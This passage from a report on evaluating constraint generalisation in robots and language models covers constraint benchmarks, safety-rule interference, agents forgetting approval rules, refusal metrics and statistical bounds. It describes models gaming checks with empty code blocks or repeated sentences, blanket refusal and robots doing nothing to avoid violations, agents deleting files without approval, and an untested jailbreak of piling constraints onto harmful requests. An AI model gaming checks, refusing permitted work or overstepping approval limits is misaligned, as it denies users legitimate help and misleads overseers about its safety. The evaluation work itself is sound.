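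The propositions also have to exist before training. Guo and colleagues list adapting to unseen propositions as an open problem, so "arbitrary" formulas in the GenZ-LTL study are any formulas made from the trained propositions. A limit on contact force would need a new proposition and matching sensor readings. A clearance of ten centimetres would need a new proposition if the existing one means "closer than two centimetres to a mug". LTL thus helps with new combinations but not, by itself, with new types or values.

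GenZ-LTL's merging of sensor readings also requires the robot to have a separate reading for each proposition, with all the readings in the same form. Distances to coloured regions meet this requirement. Distance from a mug and force on a plate are different kinds of measurement, so the software can't merge them by taking the smaller number.

Diffusion-CCSP and VLTSafe also depend on information supplied to them. Diffusion-CCSP receives the constraint graph and the objects' shapes, and VLTSafe was given the labels in its tests. The results for all three designs therefore measure how well a system complies with constraints that someone else has identified.

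### Holding out a pair of constraints

None of these studies holds out a particular pair of constraint types while keeping everything else the same. The table-clearing robot's design does this with its five held-out pairs. To hold out a pair, the designer removes every training graph that contains both types if the system is like Diffusion-CCSP, or every scene in which both labels appear if it is like VLTSafe.

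With GenZ-LTL, training without subgoals that forbid both mugs and the space above the laptop may make no difference, because the software merges the two constraints before they reach the control policy. The designer should instead hold out layouts, such as those where the easiest way around a mug leads over a laptop. If the robot fails in those layouts, it has met a difficult arrangement of forbidden space that its training didn't cover.

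The designer should also vary crowding separately from the combination. For a robot trained on scenes with six objects, the share of trials finished safely might look like this:

| Objects on the table | Pairs trained together | Pairs never trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 80% | 70% |
| Ten | 48% | 42% |

Going from six objects to ten lowers the robot's success rate by 32 points even with familiar pairs. With either number of objects, the robot loses one success in eight when the pair is new. The gap between familiar and new pairs narrows from ten points to six because the robot succeeds less often overall. The advantage of varied training in the VLTSafe tests could be shrinking for the same reason, so the designer should report the relative loss as well as the gap in points.

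## Testing new combinations on language models

A tester can impose any combination of constraints on a language model by listing them in a prompt, but can't tell whether the combination is new to the model without access to its training data. Tests on commercial models can therefore measure how compliance changes as the list grows, but not how much the model's unfamiliarity with a combination contributes to failures. The largest such test is Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which supplied some of the earlier evidence on accumulated errors.

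### From one constraint to twelve

The evaluation uses 36 types of constraint on written answers, and each prompt gives a topic and one to twelve constraints. A prompt might ask for a short essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e" and uses no word longer than eight letters. Software rejects lists whose constraints contradict each other, which removes about 32 per cent of random lists of four and 98 per cent of random lists of twelve. Fixed programs made all 369,753 checks, because a judge model would have had to keep track of the same long lists that the tested models struggle with.

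For each model, Vasileva records the shortest list of constraints that the model fully meets in fewer than half of its answers. That list had seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

| Model | Constraints met (%) | Answers meeting every constraint (%) | Shortest list with under half fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
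| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6 | 24.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6 | 23.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4 | 22.4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 1 |

The other seven models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1) all fell below half at two constraints.

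The ranking partly reflects the models' different output limits. Claude 4.7 Opus could use 16,384 tokens and the others 4,096. With the lower limit, it would have ranked tenth instead of second. In a later experiment, a higher limit raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. Refusals also accounted for about half of the failures on solvable prompts by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but under 1 per cent of those by the Llama models.

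The evaluation leaves out Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the other leading models of June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. These models probably have higher thresholds. The threshold rose from two to three to seven across the three GPT models, and from two to three to six across the three Claude models, though the larger allowance explains part of the last step.

Most of the lists were probably new to the models, since 36 types form over eight million lists of seven. But the same types form only 630 pairs, and many of them resemble constraints that developers train on. The evaluation therefore mainly tests how many constraints a model can handle at once.

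### Average and all-or-nothing compliance

The first two columns of figures in the table measure different things. Suppose a model gives $m$ answers, each with $k$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{average compliance} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{joint satisfaction} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}.$$

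Average compliance counts each constraint separately, while joint satisfaction is all-or-nothing, because a single score of zero makes the product of the scores zero. The two measures are equal when there is only one constraint.

The gap between the two scores depends on how a model's failures are spread across its answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met more constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.6 against 42.1 per cent) but had fewer fully correct answers (24.1 against 39.4 per cent). Flash-Lite's failures were spread over many answers, while Pro's were concentrated in fewer, often because it left out the tags that mark the final text, so the programs checked its reasoning as well. A developer could fix much of Pro's problem by correcting that one fault, which can't be identified from either score alone.

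Neither measure is enough when the list includes a safety rule. Suppose a chatbot has seven rules about style and one against legal advice. An answer that breaks only the legal advice rule still has an average compliance of 88 per cent. It fails on joint satisfaction, but so does an answer that only leaves out a required bullet point. The tester has to report violations of the safety rule separately from violations of the style rules, and do so for each number of style rules tested.

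### Which constraints suffer most

Some constraints that models almost always meet alone become unreliable in a list, while others hardly change. The table gives averages over all 15 models for constraints that are met at least 98 per cent of the time when given alone.

| Constraint | Met when alone (%) | Met across all list lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| First letters of sentences spell a word | 99 | 50 |
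| Exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99 | 67 |
| Include certain words | 98 | 80 |
| No digits | 99 | 83 |
| Avoid one word | 98 | 90 |

Vasileva sorts the types into eight groups. Performance on structural constraints, such as exact counts, falls by about 7.3 per cent of its starting level with each added constraint, roughly twice as much as for constraints on particular letters and words. But performance on the acrostic is also poor, even though it belongs to the letters-and-words group, so the groups don't fully explain the pattern.

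How often models nearly succeed is a better predictor. An answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails but earns 96 per cent partial credit. Constraints with a large gap between partial credit and full success tend to degrade faster (a correlation of 0.58 in absolute value). Vasileva's explanation is that the models understand these constraints but can't keep track of them throughout the answer. Avoiding a letter is an exception because it has a large gap but declines little. In 71 per cent of those failures, the forbidden letter appears in the first fifth of the answer, so losing track over a long text is not the usual cause.

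Models also use shortcuts to satisfy constraints. When a prompt required a certain number of code blocks, 82 per cent of the passing answers contained empty blocks. Another constraint requires the sequence of sentence lengths, in words, to be the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B met it by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, while Claude 4.7 Opus wrote different sentences and was off by one word in two places.

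### Weak coupling and independent errors

Vasileva describes the constraints as weakly coupled because an answer's failure on one is a poor predictor of its failure on another. Of 601 pairs of constraints, 54 per cent had correlations within 0.05 of zero and only one had a correlation below −0.05. Vasileva concludes that no choice of constraints avoids the collapse and that only making models more reliable on each constraint will help.

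The correlations show that meeting one constraint rarely interferes with meeting another. They don't show whether a constraint's difficulty depends on which other constraint it is combined with, because they compare failures only among answers to prompts that contain both. An acrostic might be much harder to write when combined with a word count than with a ban on digits, and the correlation could be zero in both cases. To find out, the tester would compare the acrostic's success rate in each combination.

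The fall is much larger than independent errors would produce at the error rate for single constraints, though not necessarily at other error rates. GPT-5.5 met 98.4 per cent of constraints that it faced alone. If that rate held in longer lists and errors were independent, it would meet all seven constraints in 89 per cent of answers ($0.984^7$), but it did so in fewer than half.

In lists of six, however, GPT-5.5 met only 85.8 per cent of the constraints. If failures at that rate were independent, 40 per cent of answers would be fully correct ($0.858^6$), but at least 50 per cent were. The model's main problem is that every constraint becomes harder to meet in a longer list.

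Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven to eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 11.5 percentage points, but did not help Claude 4.7 Opus.

Failures overlap more when constraints are closely related. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which starts with a programming task that has one constraint and adds another at each of three further levels. The results below are for GPT-4o on constraints involving data structures, such as which structure to use, which operations to perform on it and how many elements it may hold.

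| Constraints | Average compliance (%) | Joint satisfaction (%) | Joint satisfaction if failures were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 42.4 | 18.8 | 3.2 |

With four constraints, GPT-4o satisfied all of them about six times as often as it would have if failures were independent. A program that uses the wrong structure will often fail the constraints on its operations too, and some tasks are probably harder in every respect. The benchmark's headline fall from 54.5 to 18.8 per cent comes only from this model and this category. That figure is for how often all the constraints were satisfied together, and average compliance fell by only 12 points.

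MultiCodeIF also tested repair, using software feedback that identified the broken constraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rose from 63.0 to 83.4 per cent over four rounds, a much larger gain than Vasileva's models made by checking their own work. But the starting figure matches the model's score on tasks with one constraint, so the gain may not extend to combinations.

### Safety rules among ordinary instructions

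Some safety rules, such as a ban on legal advice, need a judge to decide whether the model followed them. A long list of these rules can cause both the judge and the model to make mistakes. Other safety rules are as easy to check as a sentence count. For example, a log of an agent's actions shows whether it asked for approval before deleting a file.

Safety rules may be easier to combine than count constraints. A ban on legal advice doesn't affect most replies, and a model can comply with any number of such bans by refusing. Such bans resemble the instruction to avoid one word, which models kept following best as lists grew. But a safety rule may have to override everything else in the prompt, and Vasileva's constraints all had equal rank. Vasileva warns that an attacker could exploit the collapse by attaching many constraints to a harmful request, but did not test this. A tester could give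 a model the same harmful requests with zero, four and eight style rules attached, along with harmless requests to detect blanket refusal.

Safety rules and style rules already appear together in system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected real system prompts and found an average of 5.1 "guardrails" per prompt, counting any instruction that a response can clearly pass or fail. One chatbot plays a duck that may answer only in quacks and actions, and must not reveal its secret history unless the user says a certain phrase. A user who orders the duck to speak English and reveal its history tests both rules at once.

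Mu and colleagues also added between one and 20 rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. Each rule required the model to produce particular text under a particular condition. The success rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules grew, although no user tried to break the rules. These models are now old, and the added rules had nothing to do with safety.

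*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tests a system prompt that mixes safety rules against stereotyping, dangerous advice and copyrighted text with an ordinary instruction to answer simple questions briefly. The researchers had trained their models to follow system prompts over conflicting user requests, using no examples about safety. The test therefore combines new types of rule with a familiar order of priority. Repeating it without the instruction about length would show whether adding ordinary instructions makes the models less likely to follow the safety rules.

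An agent may also be given a safety rule long before it needs to apply it. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After other harmless exchanges, the user asks it to carry on tidying. In each scenario, the researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the later request repeated the rule.

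GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 1.0 per cent of runs when the conversation was short or the request repeated the rule, and in 12.4 per cent when the conversation was long and had no reminder. If the risk stayed the same each time, an agent that resumed five tasks in long conversations without a reminder would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one unsafe result. The four other models tested through online services had rates of 8.9 to 9.7 per cent without a reminder and 0.2 to 2.9 per cent with one.

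A reminder removes most of the problem, so in most failures the agent is able to follow the rule, but the rule no longer influences its choice. Shen and colleagues built a defence that stores each rule with the situations in which it applies, adds it back to the prompt when a matching task arrives, and checks proposed actions before they take effect. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions. Each scenario tests only one safety rule, so the results don't show how well the defence would handle several rules, especially rules that modify one another, like those in Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid.

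### Safety rules built to combine

In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of safety rules. They used five kinds of content that a service might allow for adults but not for children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. An operator can forbid any combination of them. MOSAIC learns a few "control tokens" for each category, whereas the usual approach is to describe the forbidden categories in the prompt. Each control token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word at the start of the input. The language model stays unchanged.

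The table compares the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, with five tokens per category. A wrongful refusal is a refusal of a request outside the forbidden categories.

| Forbidden categories | Description in prompt: forbidden requests refused (%) | Description in prompt: wrongful refusals (%) | MOSAIC: forbidden requests refused (%) | MOSAIC: wrongful refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | 10.2 | 99.8 | 4.3 |
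| 2 | 62.0 | 13.6 | 99.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 11.2 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 13.9 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

Accumulated errors can't explain the fall from 76.7 to 44.5 per cent, because the researchers wrote each request for a single category and the model has to apply only one rule to it, however many the prompt contains. Each rule became less effective when the prompt included others. This is direct evidence that interference affects safety rules as well as formats, although it comes from a small model that Meta released in 2024.

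MOSAIC's near-perfect scores are not evidence about new combinations, because every combination in the test had its own training examples and only the requests were new. For each size of combination, Peng and colleagues divided a fixed number of training examples equally among all combinations of that size. The model learned to give a fixed refusal to forbidden requests. It also learned to answer other requests as it would without the tokens, which kept wrongful refusals low.

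In one test, the researchers removed part of the method by training each category's tokens separately and combining them only at test time. The model then refused about 50 per cent of forbidden requests with two categories active and 33 per cent with three. These are the rates we would expect if the model followed one category's tokens and ignored the rest. Rules learned separately failed to work together even in this simple combination, where the model only had to refuse whatever any of the rules forbade.

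Later experiments added one or two categories to an initial pair while keeping the old tokens fixed, and refusals stayed above 99 per cent. But a single score for each stage doesn't separate combinations that the new tokens were trained on from any that they weren't. The researchers could test this cleanly by leaving out every training combination that includes both alcohol and betting. That would remove seven of the 30 combinations of one to four categories, and alcohol and betting would each still appear with the other three categories.

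Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, build the combination into geometry. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, $f$. Their method, the Safety Polytope, learns flat surfaces that enclose a safe region. Text counts as safe only if it is on the right side of every surface:

$$\phi_k^{\top} f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for every surface } k,$$

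where $\phi_k$ sets the direction of surface $k$ and $\xi_k$ its position. If the model's internal state leaves the region while it is writing, the software looks for the smallest change that brings the state back.

The researchers trained the surfaces on examples labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". Some surfaces specialised, including one that responds to kidnapping, but others respond to several kinds of harm. An operator therefore can't pick out the surface for a particular written rule and switch it on or off.

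For each language model, Chen, As and Krause trained the surfaces on the three most effective of eight attack methods, then tested them on nine methods, including those three. The attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B and from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent on Ministral-8B, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. This is good evidence that the surfaces work in new settings. But the experiments did not test new combinations, because the surfaces were trained together and always applied together.

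In principle, the geometry suits new combinations better than control tokens do. Adding a surface can only shrink the safe region, so it can't cause the software to accept text that another surface rejects. Correcting the text is harder, because a change that satisfies one surface may cross another, much as one robot safety filter can undo another's correction. The software also finds only an approximate correction, and Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack. The researchers could test new combinations by learning surfaces for fraud and for violence from separate data, joining them, and comparing the result with surfaces trained on both. They would also have to check that the corrected answers still make sense.

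## Scoring the tests and stating what they show

The designer of the table-clearing robot can report every result in one table, with a row for trained constraints and a row for each way a constraint can be new. The figures below are invented.

| Test | What the designer tested | Trials with a violation | Task completed | Completed without a violation | Needless caution | Ceiling model: completed without a violation |
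|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constraints | 42 constraints of six types | 4% | 95% | 92% | 2% | 91% |
| New values | 18 values of the same types | 6% | 91% | 87% | 4% | 89% |
| New settings | 12 unfamiliar mugs | 24% | 92% | 70% | 3% | 88% |
| New types | 2 types | 5% | 38% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| New combinations | 5 pairs of trained types | 21% | 84% | 66% | 6% | 68% |

To measure needless caution, the designer repeats the scenes with the constraint removed, or too loose to matter, and counts the trials in which the robot still stops or takes a long detour. For a language model, the equivalent would be counting refusals of harmless requests. The ceiling model has also trained on the tested constraints, so its score shows how hard they are for a robot that has practised them.

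On trained constraints, the robot does as well as the ceiling model. If it had done badly on them, low scores in the other rows would be weak evidence of poor generalization.

On new values, the robot did only two points worse than the ceiling model, but the average could hide a dangerous result for a single value. If the robot broke the ten-centimetre clearance in 41 per cent of trials and the other 17 constraints in 4 per cent each, the row's average would still be 6 per cent. The designer should therefore publish the result for each value as well.

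With unfamiliar mugs, the robot clears nearly as many tables as before but breaks its constraint in a quarter of trials. The ceiling model scores 18 points higher, so training with more varied mugs would probably help. A test with a different arm would need its own row.

For new types, the robot had a low violation rate, 5 per cent, but it completed only 38 per cent of the tasks and was needlessly cautious in over half the trials where the limit didn't matter. It seems to react to an unfamiliar rule by doing very little. The ceiling model completed 74 per cent of the tasks safely, so most of them were possible.

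The robot commits many violations on the new combinations, but the ceiling model, which has practised these pairs, does only two points better. The pairs are hard even with practice, so better planning or control would help more than training on further pairs. In the meantime, an owner should keep mugs away from laptops.

### Why the violation rate is not enough

A robot that never moves and a language model that refuses every request both have a violation rate of zero. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on 200 household tasks with safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Three pretrained models with no training on these tasks followed the rules in 78 to 83 per cent of runs but completed the task in fewer than 2 per cent. In at least half of the runs that counted as safe, the arm never touched a relevant object.

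The violation rate is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{robot engages}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{robot engages}),$$

where a robot engages when it first touches an object that matters to the task. After training on safe demonstrations, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged in 84 per cent of runs instead of 41. Violations in those runs fell from 54 to 21 per cent, and the overall rate fell from 22.3 to 17.5. For another model, $\pi_0$, the overall rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent, although violations became less common among the runs in which it engaged. Both facts matter to an owner. The arm is safer each time it acts, but it acts so much more often that it causes more accidents.

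Task success is just as misleading on its own. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing robot tests. Fifteen control policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. The report table therefore has a column for tasks completed without a violation. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) uses the same measure for agents that operate websites and calls it "Completion under Policy". This measure can't replace the others, because a system can score low either by stopping or by causing damage.

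For language models, *RefusalBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison on biological research requests. It uses Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the models tested, but the model barely distinguished between the two, with a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

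A model can have a low violation rate without refusing everything. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. The models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless instructions on average, and those with fewer violations were no more likely to refuse them. Without the harmless instructions, the study could not have ruled out blanket refusal.

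The violation rate should also cover only trials in which the system could have broken the rule. If a robot passes over a laptop in 10 of 100 trials, but only 40 of the scenes contain a laptop, its violation rate is 25 per cent. Fan and colleagues likewise drop their rule against tilting objects when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. Before any run, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists the harmful outcomes possible in each task, and it calculates a separate rate for each. Deciding in advance which trials count prevents testers from excluding inconvenient ones later.

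Some violations are also much worse than others. If the contact limit is 200 newtons, forces of 201 and 500 newtons each add one violation to a simple count. Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity score, which here rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400.

### Counting types

Suppose the robot had passed on both held-out types, force and temperature, in 500 trials each. The 1,000 trials would give good evidence about those two types but very little about any others. For a claim about new types in general, the sample size is the number of types, which here is two.

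Let $q$ be the share of all possible types on which the robot would fail. If the designer draws $n$ types at random, the robot passes on all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $q$ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With five types, $0.05^{1/5}$ is about 0.55, so the robot could still fail on up to 45 per cent of types.

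| Randomly chosen types, all passed | Share of types that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 58 | 5% |

A single failure makes the bound much worse. If the robot passes on four types out of five, the exact calculation gives a bound of 66 per cent. The designer also has to define a pass before the test, for example as a score within five points of the ceiling model's.

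These bounds assume that the tested types were drawn at random from a list of every type that matters, but no such list exists for kitchens or chatbots. Test designers choose types that their simulator can measure or that a benchmark already covers. Developers are likely to have thought about the same types, so the robot may fail more often on the types that everyone overlooked. Passing two related types is also weaker evidence than passing two unrelated ones, because a robot that handles a force limit, for example, will probably handle a pressure limit too.

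*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Similarly, with enough trials, the designer can describe precisely how the robot behaves under the tested force and temperature limits, even if few types were tested. The designer needs the bound only for claims about other types.

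*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how language models respond to manipulation, treats each of its 20 scenario families as one unit. It calculates margins of error with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 20 families at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the variants of each family together. According to the paper, the results describe variation among the constructed families and are not guarantees about real use. The bootstrap would fail for two types that both pass, because every redraw would contain only passes and the margin of error would be zero.

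### Counting trials

The same formula applies to a single constraint if $n$ is the number of independent trials. With no violations in 300 trials, the violation rate is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 clean episodes to show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and would need 59 at 95 per cent.

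Detecting rare harms takes far larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Ruling out a rate that high at 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 3,000 prompts.

Trials are often not independent. If the designer runs ten trials in each of 30 scenes, a badly placed camera can affect all ten trials in a scene. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

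$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same scene. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 trials are worth about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0 to about 1.9 per cent. Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

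Prompts written from a shared template cause the same problem for language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. Miller advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Similarly, if an attacker adapts each of 100 messages to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

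Repeated answers to one prompt don't count as new prompts either, but they are useful because a model's answers can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run matched the majority result for only 92.5 per cent of prompts. It recommends at least three runs. Testers who repeat prompts need to state whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. For four of 328 prompts, it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful one.

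The usual margin of error is also unsuitable for small tests. Its standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, so it is zero when a system passes every trial. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on simulated data. For small independent samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both available in standard software. For small grouped samples, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable margins. Miller's correction suits tests with many groups, but a test of new types rarely has enough.

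Comparisons with the ceiling model also have a margin of error. According to *Physical AI*, the difference between scores of 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may be chance. By that standard, the two-point gap for new combinations in the report table could easily be chance too. Running both robots in the same scenes usually makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult scene tends to lower both scores.

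### Diagnosing a failed row

When a row falls well below the ceiling model or contains too many violations, four checks help to find the cause.

| Check | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a compliant action | none exists | a faulty test case, unless stopping counts as compliance |
| Ask the system whether the rule applies | wrong answer | failure to recognise the constraint |
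| Ask the system whether the rule applies | right answer, but it breaks the rule | failure to comply |
| Supply the correct interpretation | violations mostly disappear | poor recognition or interpretation |
| Supply the correct interpretation | violations continue | poor control, or no suitable behaviour to draw on |
| Test each constraint alone | it fails on one alone | that constraint, whatever the combination |
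| Test each constraint alone | it passes alone but fails on the combination more often than the separate rates predict | interference |

The search for a compliant action comes first, because the other checks mean little if the robot could not have complied. The designer can use a planner, as when choosing the pairs, or have a person demonstrate a solution. Peng and colleagues recorded 40 safe and successful demonstrations of each of their 200 basic tasks, so they know each task can be completed safely.

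For a language model, the tester should also confirm that the rule was still in the prompt when the model acted. An agent's software may drop the rule when it shortens a long conversation. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the rule reached the model and whether the model complied.

Asking a system about the rule can act as a reminder, so the tester should ask in a separate copy of the trial. A robot that can't answer questions can mark the space it considers forbidden. A wrong answer is good evidence of a recognition failure, but a right answer doesn't prove the system uses this knowledge when it acts, since some models judged an action forbidden and still preferred it.

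The correct interpretation has to be in a form that the control policy can use, such as a map of forbidden space. Stating it in another sentence may not be enough. When Peng and colleagues added the safety rule to the robots' instructions in words, safety scores on the jar tasks rose by 11 to 13 points for all three models tested, but on stacking tasks the scores of two models fell by 7 to 8 points.

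In the earlier example with unfamiliar mugs, giving the robot the true forbidden space removed most of the violations, so the main problem is recognition. If the robot correctly answers that the force limit applies, but still stops when the designer gives it a direct reading of the force and the limit, it probably hasn't learned to press gently and needs practice at that.

Researchers have used these checks separately, but nobody appears to have tested them as a complete procedure. A system can also have several faults at once, so fixing one may only reveal another. After developers use a failed row to improve the robot, they need new held-out constraints for the next test, because the old ones have influenced its design.

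### What each row permits someone to claim

Each row supports a claim about the constraints and conditions in it. The overclaims below are all easy to make from good results.

| Row | A claim that good results permit | A common overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained constraints | The robot keeps these 42 constraints in scenes like those in training. | The robot is safe. |
| New values | It follows untrained values within the tested range. | It follows any value the owner enters. |
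| New settings | It keeps the mug rule with unfamiliar mugs. | It handles new types of constraint. |
| New types | It follows force and temperature limits without having trained on them. | It follows any rule the owner states. |
| New combinations | It handles these five pairs about as well as a robot that practised them. | It handles any combination of its rules. |

The easiest mistake to make with language models is probably calling new wording a new type. A thousand rephrased requests for legal advice test one type in a thousand settings. Changing several familiar limits at once, as in the CORMA experiments, tests new values even if the set of limits is new. Success with pairs of constraints doesn't show that a model can handle seven at once, since each added constraint can make the others harder to meet.

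A claim that the robot learned to follow a rule also needs a comparison with a robot that has had no safety training, which might comply just as often. Kaur similarly argues that if an attack on language models succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, one failed attempt is not evidence that a model is safe.

Tests can also become too easy to separate good systems from better ones. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed an average of 92 to 94 per cent of items in three of the four HELM Safety refusal datasets they examined. If every system scores that high on both trained and held-out constraints, a small generalization gap may mean only that the test was easy.

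A claim should include the unit, the sample size and the comparison. For the new combinations, the designer could write: "On five pairs of constraint types that never occurred together in training, the robot completed 66 per cent of tasks without a violation, compared with 68 per cent for a robot trained on those pairs." If a test finds no failures, the claim should give an upper bound on the failure rate instead of zero. After 520 independent prompts with no harmful output, a developer can claim a rate below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, for prompts like those in the test. This bound does not apply to other kinds of request, because the test did not sample them.
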